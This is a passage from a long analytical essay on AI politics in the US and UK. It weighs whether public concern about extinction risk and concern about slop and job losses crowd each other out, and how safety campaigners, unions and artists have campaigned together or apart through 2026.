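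To audit effects on jobs, an auditor would have to visit the employer, because the developer often doesn't know whom its customers have dismissed. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but when Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024), they found only 18 that had posted one. A missing audit doesn't prove a violation, because the law lets employers decide whether their tools are covered. A new audit law should let a regulator decide whether a tool is covered.

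**Whistleblower protection** under SB 53 mainly covers employees who assess or manage serious safety risks, when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, publicly accused the company in 2024 of breaking copyright law, which is not a catastrophic risk. Other laws protect many employees who report crimes to the authorities, but much of what content and labour campaigners object to is legal, such as a platform knowingly recommending slop because it keeps people watching, or an employer planning to replace a department with AI.

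A law for both groups would therefore have to protect disclosures about specified harms, even when those harms are legal, and cover contractors. The people who label data and moderate content often work for outside firms, and they may know more about low-quality content than anyone on the developer's safety team. Companies would reasonably object to a right to publish every business plan, so the law might protect only disclosures to a regulator.

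**Legal liability** is the hardest of the four to extend, and it has weaknesses even for catastrophes. A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of damages gives it little extra reason to avoid a disaster costing ten times its value. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* proposes that developers face strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or carelessness, as soon as they cross a forbidden threshold. Lawmakers could also require insurance, which would give insurers a financial reason to inspect developers before covering them.

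Slop has the opposite problem, because each person's loss is too small to sue over. If a million people each waste two minutes on a fake guide, and their time is worth $20 an hour, they lose about $670,000 in total but only 67 cents each. A regulator would have to impose a fixed penalty, probably on the platform or advertising network that made money from the page. One pending federal bill, the SCAM Act, takes this approach to fraudulent advertisements. According to Steptoe, it would prohibit platforms from showing these ads if they accepted payment for them and failed to take reasonable steps to keep them off the platform.

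The first part of Blackburn's proposal would give developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. When a content farm uses AI to produce low-quality content, the user is the farm's operator, not the readers or the copywriters who lost their jobs. To protect them, the duty would have to extend to anyone the product foreseeably harms, and judges would have to decide how far it went.

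They would probably fall well short of covering lost jobs, because losing work to a cheaper competitor isn't a legal wrong. US law does require large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and those that don't can owe their workers back pay for each missing day of notice. Congress could extend this to smaller layoffs caused by AI, but an employer that gave proper notice would owe nothing for the jobs themselves.

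## Does public concern about one problem crowd out the other?

Extending a frontier law to cover spam or layoffs would require legislators' time and voters' interest, and some people think there is too little of either to deal with both sets of problems. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A British House of Lords report likewise warned that fears for humanity's survival must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

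*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to pay some attention to extinction, but it doesn't show whether doing so reduces attention to present harms.

The opposite claim is that concern about slop and job losses crowds out concern about extinction. Newspapers and legislatures have limited time for AI, and they could spend it all on fake recipes and layoffs instead of superintelligence. Masley's fear that voters will mistake a data centre moratorium for serious AI regulation is one version of this claim.

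Both claims depend on people having a fixed amount of attention for AI. But someone who reads about the risk of extinction from AI may start to take AI more seriously in general, and pay less attention to unrelated subjects such as football.

### Do stories about extinction reduce concern about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi tested the first claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

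In each experiment, three groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, another about harms it already causes, and the third about its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be.

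Stories about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase could easily be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests.

One result supports the distraction claim. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the same allowance for multiple tests. The third experiment was larger and found an increase of 0.11 points. Its published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.29 points either way, so a small distraction effect is still possible, but a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

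Participants in the third experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. They thought both kinds of harm would have a similar impact if they happened. This suggests that people are less worried about extinction mainly because they think it is less likely.

The experiments showed participants five headlines in one sitting, which may not have the same effect as years of news coverage. The participants were paid volunteers from an online panel in 2024, when AI was much weaker. The immediate harms included bias, misinformation and job losses, so the results provide little evidence about slop.

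Rating scales also let participants give every risk the top score, so they don't have to choose between risks as an editor with one front page does. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank the harms, which is closer to the editor's choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes drew the suitably modest conclusion that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

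### Do worries about AI rise and fall together?

The article doesn't analyse the opposite claim, although one of its groups read only about present harms. The best evidence on that claim is indirect. For *Study Report*, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI, including slop, plagiarism of human work, job losses and superintelligence. People who worried more about one problem tended to worry more about the others. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

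If worrying about slop usually kept people from worrying about superintelligence, the two concerns should have been negatively correlated. But some people may choose high numbers for everything, which would produce positive correlations regardless of their views. The survey also can't show what would happen if newspapers doubled their coverage of slop.

People worried most about misinformation, followed by scams, authoritarian control and job losses. They worried less about slop and superintelligence, though on average they were at least "somewhat concerned" about each. Neither problem seems to worry people enough to crowd out the other.

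Google searches also suggest that interest in one AI problem can spread to others. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation" rose with them, and searches for "AI extinction" had a smaller peak, which the researchers attribute to the same story. Search data is volatile and reveals little about people's opinions, but if attention to AI were fixed, a story about a teenager and a chatbot should have reduced searches about extinction.

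Trends over several years are harder to establish. According to one claim, the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public over AI risk, found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. If that is right, concern fell while safety campaigners were talking almost entirely about this risk.

Trippenbach and Scala, who both work at Seismic, give a different account. Their paper cites the foundation's 2025 report as evidence that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60 percent. That report is based on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. A single survey can't show a two-year fall, so the 67 percent figure probably comes from a different poll, and differences in the question or the countries could explain much of the gap. The claimed fall is therefore poor evidence that people have stopped worrying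 about loss of control.

British opinion of AI in general has changed slowly. The share of adults who see more risks than benefits rose from 48 percent in October 2023 to 52 percent in June 2026, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*. The think tank IPPR describes public concern as "rising sharply", which may be true of particular problems, but this general measure rose only four percentage points.

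### What makes people act?

In Seismic's survey, 57 percent of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, slightly fewer than the roughly 60 percent concerned about loss of control. Responses to the two problems are very different when researchers ask what would make people act.

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Besides the two Seismic employees, the team included one person from Blue State, a campaign agency, and one from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes:

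- children
- existential risk
- inequality
- jobs
- mental health
- weapons of mass destruction

Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random. People picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. After 15 questions, the average person had seen each message about three times.

The theme of jobs did best, children came second and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

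The researchers suggest three reasons: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. One counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that strongly affected public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. They admit they have no direct evidence that any of the three mechanisms applies to AI.

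The ranking is easy to overinterpret because the method only compares messages with one another. If a message about jobs would persuade six people in 100 to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade five, the extinction message could still lose most of the comparisons, although it would work almost as well. It's also possible that none of the messages would persuade many people to act. In the team's focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

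Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of each one mattered too. One unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Better writing might raise the average for extinction, though the researchers found that theme mattered more than style. None of the themes was slop or creative work, so the test can't show how either would have compared with extinction.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring what people do. In March 2026 it ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about harms from AI and then had a chance to act. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site that raises money for charitable projects, the Lab planned to divide people among eight conditions and measure both their intentions and actions such as signing a petition. If the final trial kept eight equal groups, each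 had about 430 people.

The Lab scored each harm on an index of willingness to act:

| Harm from AI | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

These scores are index values, not percentages. A score of 100 can't mean that everyone who read about the environment took action, because only a little over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The scores also don't show that reading about the environment moved seven times as many people to act as reading about extinction did, because an index can turn a difference of a few percentage points in behaviour into a gap of dozens of points.

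Jobs ranked first in the American test, which had no environmental theme, and well behind the environment in the British one. In both, jobs ranked clearly ahead of extinction. The two teams used different methods in different countries, so that order is probably fairly reliable, at least for now.

This result may not last, because people respond to the news. The trial coincided with a scandal over people using Grok, an AI model, to make sexualised images of real people, and the Lab noticed a surge of anger about child safety in participants' written answers. The environment's score may also partly reflect existing British campaigns about climate change. The Lab has links to those campaigns, since its founder worked with Extinction Rebellion and its funders include the Climate Emergency Fund. It registered its plans in advance, which limits how far its sympathies could affect the analysis,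 but it still chose how to describe each harm.

People may not act on the AI harm that frightens them most. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Social Change Lab found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. People may feel they can oppose a data centre in their town but can't influence what an army buys.

Neither experiment tests the distraction claim directly. A leaflet about jobs would probably get more signatures than one about extinction, but the experiments don't show whether reading about jobs makes people easier or harder to interest in extinction risk.

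### Which laws do people support?

People show much more concern about extinction when pollsters ask about policy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against existential risk, commissioned a survey of 1,004 likely US voters in February 2026. Its *New Poll* (2026) reports that 69 percent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, while 9 percent disagreed. It also reports 77 percent support for labeling AI content that people could mistake for human work.

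If 77 percent support labels and 69 percent support the prohibition, at least 46 percent must support both.

But the poll probably overstates how firm this support is. People tend to agree with pollsters' statements, and the superintelligence statement didn't mention anything voters might lose, such as new medicines. The main question asked people to choose between two broad visions of AI, and 80 percent preferred the one in which people stay in charge. But that vision also included protecting children, strong privacy rights and preventing the concentration of power, so people who had never thought about superintelligence had other reasons to choose it.

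Researchers at King's College London asked the British public about jobs. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects. Slides by one of the researchers, Simperl (2026), in *More fear than hope*, give the wording of a prediction that participants judged, which came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The exact questions matter a good deal in comparing these polls:

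| Poll | What people judged | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, US, February 2026 | "AI-generated content that could be mistaken for human content must be clearly labeled" | 77% agree |
| Future of Life Institute, US, February 2026 | Prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable, with strong public support | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
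| Future of Life Institute, US, February 2026 | Require independent oversight and review before development of highly autonomous AI | 77% agree |
| Simperl, UK, published in 2026 | Within five years, AI will "eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" | 56% very or fairly likely |
| King's College London, UK, June 2026 | Whether AI has more risks or more benefits | 52% more risks, 34% more benefits |

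The last two questions measure beliefs about AI, and the first three measure support for rules. A person could expect huge job losses and still oppose a ban on automation because it would make goods more expensive. The King's researchers asked about one such trade-off, and two-thirds of the public favoured close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed innovation, according to Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs*. Majorities also wanted companies that replace staff with AI to pay a levy for retraining.

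People can also support a safety measure without fearing a catastrophe. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes two rounds of American research on six policies, including a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis, tighter export controls on chips and more say for citizens over data centres. Respondents backed the policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The researchers also tried to persuade people to worry by citing warnings from the heads of AI companies, which worked fairly well with liberals but not with conservatives.

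A shutdown rule appeals to people for many reasons, including the risk that an ordinary AI system will make an expensive mistake. Safety campaigners can therefore win support for some policies from people who worry mainly about jobs or scams. However, Seismic found that people ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. A voter who wants a ban on superintelligence may still choose a candidate because of food prices.

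### Do legislators have time for both?

The distraction claim is most plausible in a legislature, where time is limited. A committee with ten days for AI this year can't spend the same day on both deepfakes and frontier models, even if its constituents are worried about both. But public pressure about either problem might persuade the committee to find more than ten days. None of these experiments or polls measured how legislators divide their time.

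Lawmakers appear able to handle both problems at once. The EU included labels for AI content and duties for the most powerful models in the same act, and California has passed a separate law on each. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 followed months of public warnings about extinction from AI, but it covered fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models.

Britain's Bletchley Park summit, held a few days later, fits the claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risk were about extreme dangers, and only one was about present harms to society. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to those harms. That may be true, but leaving the harms to other processes is also a convenient way to postpone dealing with them.

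Legislators may also respond to different arguments than the public does. The campaign group ControlAI began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024, and by May 2026 it reported that 125 of them had signed a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. The statement refers to the risk of extinction, the theme that did so badly with the public. Signing takes very little time, but it was followed by two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment in the Commons, which took more.

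Those debates might have replaced others about copyright or jobs, or debates unrelated to AI. Researchers could investigate this by counting the hours committees spent on each AI problem before and after a sudden rise in public attention to one of them. Even then, it would be hard to know what the committees would have done without that rise.

Passing a law on one problem could crowd out legislation on the other, even if the public can worry about both at once. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that campaigns about immediate harms may lead no further than measures such as parental controls for chatbots, which could calm the public without giving regulators any power over dangerous models. Parliament could then treat its work on AI as finished.

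## Where have the two sides campaigned together, and what did they win?

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, campaigned for two California laws on digital replicas and also endorsed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two replica laws on 17 September 2024 but vetoed SB 1047 twelve days later.

### The actors' union and SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to regulate AI models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, outside audits and a way to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The bill's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group concerned that AI could cause human extinction.

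SAG-AFTRA supported California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, although nothing in it protected actors' faces, voices or jobs. More than a hundred Hollywood figures signed a separate letter urging Governor Newsom to approve it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it would burden harmless uses.

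There is no sign that signing the replica laws made it easier for Newsom to veto SB 1047. But SAG-AFTRA had its own bills, so its members lost little from the veto, and the union had no strong reason to keep fighting. Wiener returned the next year with SB 53, which requires less of developers, and Newsom signed it.

### The vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Many technology companies and investors wanted this kind of federal preemption because they preferred one set of national rules to fifty sets of state rules. There were hardly any national rules at the time, so the clause would have left most AI unregulated.

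The clause threatened laws that many groups had won or were seeking. Musicians had won a Tennessee law in 2024 that protects their voices from AI copying. The Teamsters union wanted states to require human drivers in heavy trucks, and parents' groups wanted rules for chatbots. Safety campaigners were supporting SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York.

These groups could all defend states' freedom to pass AI laws without supporting each other's laws. This is probably why opposition to preemption has united the two sides better than any proposal for a new rule. For example, a truck driver and someone who fears superintelligence can both defend California's right to legislate.

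Unions, child-safety groups and AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute and Encode lobbied alongside 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, though no single organisation ran the campaign. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee first negotiated a five-year version of the clause, with exceptions for laws protecting children and performers. A day later she gave up on that version and moved to delete the whole clause. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it on 1 July.

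Blackburn's compromise offered something to musicians and parents but nothing to safety campaigners, and a better version might have split the campaign. However, its exceptions would have applied only to state laws that did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and many of the people they were meant to satisfy thought they were worthless.

Without the vote, SB 53 and the RAISE Act might have been unenforceable from the start, so it is the most valuable legal result of any campaign in which both sides took part, even though it created no new protection. The two sides can claim only some of the credit, because governors and attorneys general have their own reasons for defending state power.

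### Signatures against superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people eventually signed. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

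Fry had already objected to a copy of his voice that somebody made from his audiobooks, and Gordon-Levitt had argued that AI companies should pay people for the work they train on. The statement's short introduction made it easier for people like them to join because it mentioned economic obsolescence and loss of dignity as well as extinction. But the ban itself would do nothing about voice copying or payment for training work.

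No legislature has enacted such a ban. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill eleven months later, and it has not become law.

The signatures also didn't amount to a joint movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, published in late 2025, found little cohesion between Hollywood strikers, communities protesting against data centres and researchers worried about superintelligence.

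### What the Pro-Human AI Declaration asks for

The Future of Life Institute next tried to get a wider range of groups to agree on a longer list of demands. The groups drafted the list at several workshops and met in New Orleans in January 2026 to ratify it, according to the website AI Productivity. Particle News reported that the drafters included Progressive Democrats of America, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the American Federation of Teachers, a large union.

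The institute published the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on 4 March. More than 40 organisations supported it at the launch, and by early December the website listed 313 organisations and 908 individuals. The count of organisations is less impressive than it looks, because some appear twice and others are tiny businesses.

The institute also paid for publicity. Its press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), described an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

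The Declaration has 33 principles. This is roughly how they divide by the problem each one mainly addresses, though a few could reasonably go elsewhere:

| Main problem | Number | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme risk | 7 | Human control; human authority to override AI; no race to superintelligence; an off-switch; no self-replicating or shutdown-resisting designs; independent oversight of highly autonomous AI; no irreversible loss of future options |
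| Slop or creative work | 3 | Labels on AI content that could pass for human work; AI must identify itself; AI should create "authentic value" |
| Jobs | 2 | Shared prosperity; democratic support for major changes to work and society |
| Several at once | 10 | Honest claims about capabilities; no monopolies; no regulatory exemptions or bailouts; trustworthy AI; no using AI to escape liability; liability for developers and deployers; criminal penalties for some executives; independent safety standards; no undue company influence over rules; traceable failures |
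| Other problems | 11 | Family and community bonds; child protection; children's development; mental-health testing of chatbots; no addictive design; no legal personhood for AI; liberty; personal data; psychological privacy; no enfeeblement of users; professional duties for AI in fields such as medicine |

The biggest group of principles mostly reflects the concerns of parents, religious groups and privacy advocates, and isn't about extinction, slop or jobs. These people may have done as much as anyone to hold the coalition together.

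Creative workers got very little. None of the principles mentions copyright or payment for training data. They include a right to have personal data deleted from training sets, but an illustrator's published pictures aren't personal data in the usual sense. SAG-AFTRA still signed, as did Ed Newton-Rex, whose organisation Fairly Trained certifies AI models that use licensed work. The principles also omit data centres, although these were already the most popular local cause.

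The principles on superintelligence, shutdown and labels are fairly specific. Others are so broad that signatories can read them in incompatible ways:

- **Human control.** The first principle is that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". A warehouse owner who replaces the staff with AI is a person who has chosen to delegate. The owner could honestly claim to comply, and so could a union that wanted to forbid it.
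- **Shared prosperity.** One signatory may have in mind higher wages and stronger unions, and another a basic income for people who no longer work.
- **Liability.** Companies would be liable for defects, false claims about what their systems can do and inadequate safety controls. A translator who loses work to a tool that functions perfectly well has suffered from none of these.

Signing didn't commit anyone to every principle or to a particular interpretation of them. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories "agree with the spirit of" the list. The Project Liberty Institute, which promotes people's control over their own data, signed but said that parts on liability and competition would need more work.

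This looseness helps explain some surprising signatories. Whittaker, who had called existential risk a ghost story, signed alongside Bengio. Mustafa Suleyman also signed, though he had set up a superintelligence team at Microsoft months before the launch. He may believe his project meets the conditions on safety and public support, but many safety campaigners would want the same principle to stop it.

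The AFL-CIO's technology institute published its own statement instead of relying on the common text. It supported "the spirit" of the principles and added eight policies, including stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research. It also stressed AI's limits and rejected the idea that its adoption is inevitable. Merchant could not say what the head of the AFL-CIO would want from AI policy. The eight policies at least partly answer that, though none mentions superintelligence.

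The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* observed that the safety movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears. That makes the Declaration, which was meant to attract them, a poor guide to what they would support in a bill. No legislature has enacted its programme. But a few days after the launch, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from chatbots, though neither measure concerns superintelligence or slop.

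### Marches and town meetings

The two sides also tried marching together in London on 28 February 2026, when PauseAI, which wants a halt to frontier AI development, and the left-leaning group Pull the Plug organised a protest. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who worries about existential risk, attended and found most of the speeches "frankly dumb", according to Understanding AI. Hazelden didn't object to allies with different beliefs, but thought the event had become a general protest against big technology companies and that Pull the Plug wasn't really cooperating.

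One marcher's blog post isn't enough to show how the others felt. But at a shared march, each speaker can decide what the march is about, so someone who came to oppose superintelligence may end up adding to the crowd for another cause.

Three weeks later, Trazzi's march in San Francisco drew about 200 people. Most of the marchers who spoke to Understanding AI feared an AI takeover, but several speakers talked about chatbots encouraging teenagers to kill themselves. Earlier US safety protests had attracted closer to 25 people. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, has said that people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer.

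In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, about a data centre reportedly meant for Meta. These meetings usually attract about three people. More than 100 people spoke against the project, and the session lasted until after two in the morning.

If only 200 people attended, that was 2.5 percent of the township's roughly 8,000 residents. The same share of San Francisco's population would be about 20,000 people, a hundred times as many as marched there. The comparison is a little unfair to Trazzi, who was trying to persuade AI company staff, not draw the biggest possible crowd. The Howell residents also had an easier task, because the officials in the room could reject the project.

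They got what they wanted when the township paused data centre development for six months in November and the developer later withdrew. Trazzi's best result so far came from an earlier protest, a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office. Four months later, a journalist asked the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would support a pause if every other company joined, and he answered "I think so".

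The joint campaigns have mostly produced support of this kind, which no company or government has to act on:

| Campaign | Support | Change in the law |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | SAG-AFTRA, Hollywood figures, safety groups | None, because Newsom vetoed it |
| Against the ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Unions, musicians, parents, safety groups, state officials | The Senate deleted the ban |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | More than 100,000 signatures | None |
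| Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 | 908 individuals and 313 organisations | None |
| London march, 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | None |
| Howell Township meeting, 2025, for comparison | Hundreds of local residents | Six-month pause on data centres |

The publicity may still make it easier for a senator to propose a ban on superintelligence later, since both Bannon and Susan Rice, a former Democratic national security adviser, have endorsed one. But campaigners can't enforce a signature, and Suleyman's did not require Microsoft to close a laboratory.

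### The preemption fight after the Senate vote

After the July 2025 victory, Republican leaders tried to put preemption into that year's defence bill and failed. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws the government considered "onerous".

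Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what came next. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override parts of state laws like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied both times that neither a president nor an agency has the power to cancel state laws.

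States may back down even if EPIC is right. Colorado passed its act in 2024 to prevent discrimination when AI helps decide matters such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a weaker one that mainly requires notifying people. EPIC said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado's politicians had already been arguing about the original act, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

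Both sides disliked a draft federal AI bill, but for different reasons. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft in June. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years in return for audits of the leading developers twice a year. Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats attacked the freeze, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

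Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act is narrower, and it could divide the two sides more easily. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Safety campaigners have sought state laws on all three. The bill would leave states free to regulate the businesses that use AI, protect minors and enforce their general laws. A state could still require a human driver in a truck or restrict digital replicas of actors, so unions and performers would have much less to lose.

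Trahan is now trying to change this. On 19 November she called for "floor preemption", which would set a federal minimum and let states go further. If Congress gave developers a week to report a serious incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would remain in force, but the federal rule would replace California's usual 15-day deadline.

Floor preemption is harder to apply to state laws that are stronger in one respect and weaker in another. If a state gave developers only 48 hours to report incidents but counted fewer events as incidents, companies would probably ask a court to decide whether its law was more protective. Floor preemption would still give safety campaigners most of what they want from the states without taking anything away from artists or unions.

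By early December 2026, Congress had still not enacted a statute overriding state AI laws. Democrats will take control of the House in January, which makes a broad freeze on those laws less likely. But Trump could veto a bill that protects stronger state laws, and his task force can keep suing states.

### Safety donors and the Sanders camp

In the 2026 elections, the two sides sometimes backed opposing candidates. In North Carolina's fourth congressional district, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam against the incumbent Democrat, Valerie Foushee. A super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited money on elections) led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson supported Foushee, who narrowly won the primary in March. In San Francisco, Wiener ran for Congress against Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff.

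These conflicts are hard to avoid because safety donors can choose a candidate for one issue, while Sanders's supporters also care about health care, taxes and foreign policy. In Foushee's district, these criteria favored different candidates only weeks before safety protesters in San Francisco celebrated having "Bernie on our side".

Carson's network, Public First, received $20 million from Anthropic through a related non-profit. That non-profit opposes freezing state AI laws "without adequate federal safeguards", according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Unions and artists can support that position, but Anthropic also develops frontier models and agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. The Texas Tribune reported that the network's super PACs include Jobs and Democracy PAC, which a voter could easily mistake for a union group.

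The opposing network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. The networks' biggest fight was over a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Public First spent about $15 million to support Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

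Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The safety side spent nearly twice as much as its opponents on the race, and the winner agreed with much of its programme. A general lack of money doesn't explain the loss. Fortune (2026) reported that by late June "pro-safety" groups had spent nearly $28 million on the year's elections, compared with $22 million from "pro-innovation" groups. More than half of that $28 million would have gone to this one race.

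### What the November midterms showed

Leading the Future did badly in November. Its most expensive competitive race in the general election was for the Senate in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's efforts to avoid regulation. But Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either network in close races lost, so a general swing to the Democrats probably explains much of the outcome. The two networks' spending may have made little difference.

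*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side supported by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. Most of the often-quoted $250 million came from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent about $170 million. AI super PACs spent about $79 million, including the safety side's money.

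Politicians of both parties attacked data centres. In Wyoming, the Republican Chuck Gray won a House primary after promising to "stop data centers" and calling for a federal ban, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate for governor ran advertisements against "data center David Crowley".

Candidates who called for pauses on data center construction won the governorships of Georgia, Maine and Texas, according to Ruddock (2026) in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. Democrats also took control of the commission that regulates Georgia's electricity companies. Ruddock warns, however, that a single issue rarely decides a statewide election, and that voters had many other concerns, including grocery prices.

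The local ballot measures avoid that difficulty because people voted on data centres alone. In Ohio, a bipartisan movement called Conserve Ohio supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages. All ten passed, several with more than 70 percent of the vote, and they are enforceable laws, unlike the principles signed after New Orleans. But *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that the voters' main concerns were electricity costs and local control, so safety campaigners will still have to seek their support for a superintelligence ban.

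## Should the two sides form a coalition?

Safety campaigners disagree about whether to seek that support. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, which organised the London march with Pull the Plug, wrote beforehand that the vast majority of people in AI safety favour joint protests in theory. In Miller's experience, they become wary when the partner is a real group that doesn't emphasise existential risk. Miller found Pull the Plug's organisers sincere and good to work with, but kept PauseAI's name, sign-up page and demands separate from theirs.

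### A broad movement

The first argument for a broad movement is that there are few safety campaigners. Transformer reported that Trazzi's march in San Francisco drew a small crowd, mostly men and nearly all white. One sign read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", a joke about the chips that train and run most AI. AI slop about the march showed a dense crowd and a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner, which is close to the movement McCoy wants.

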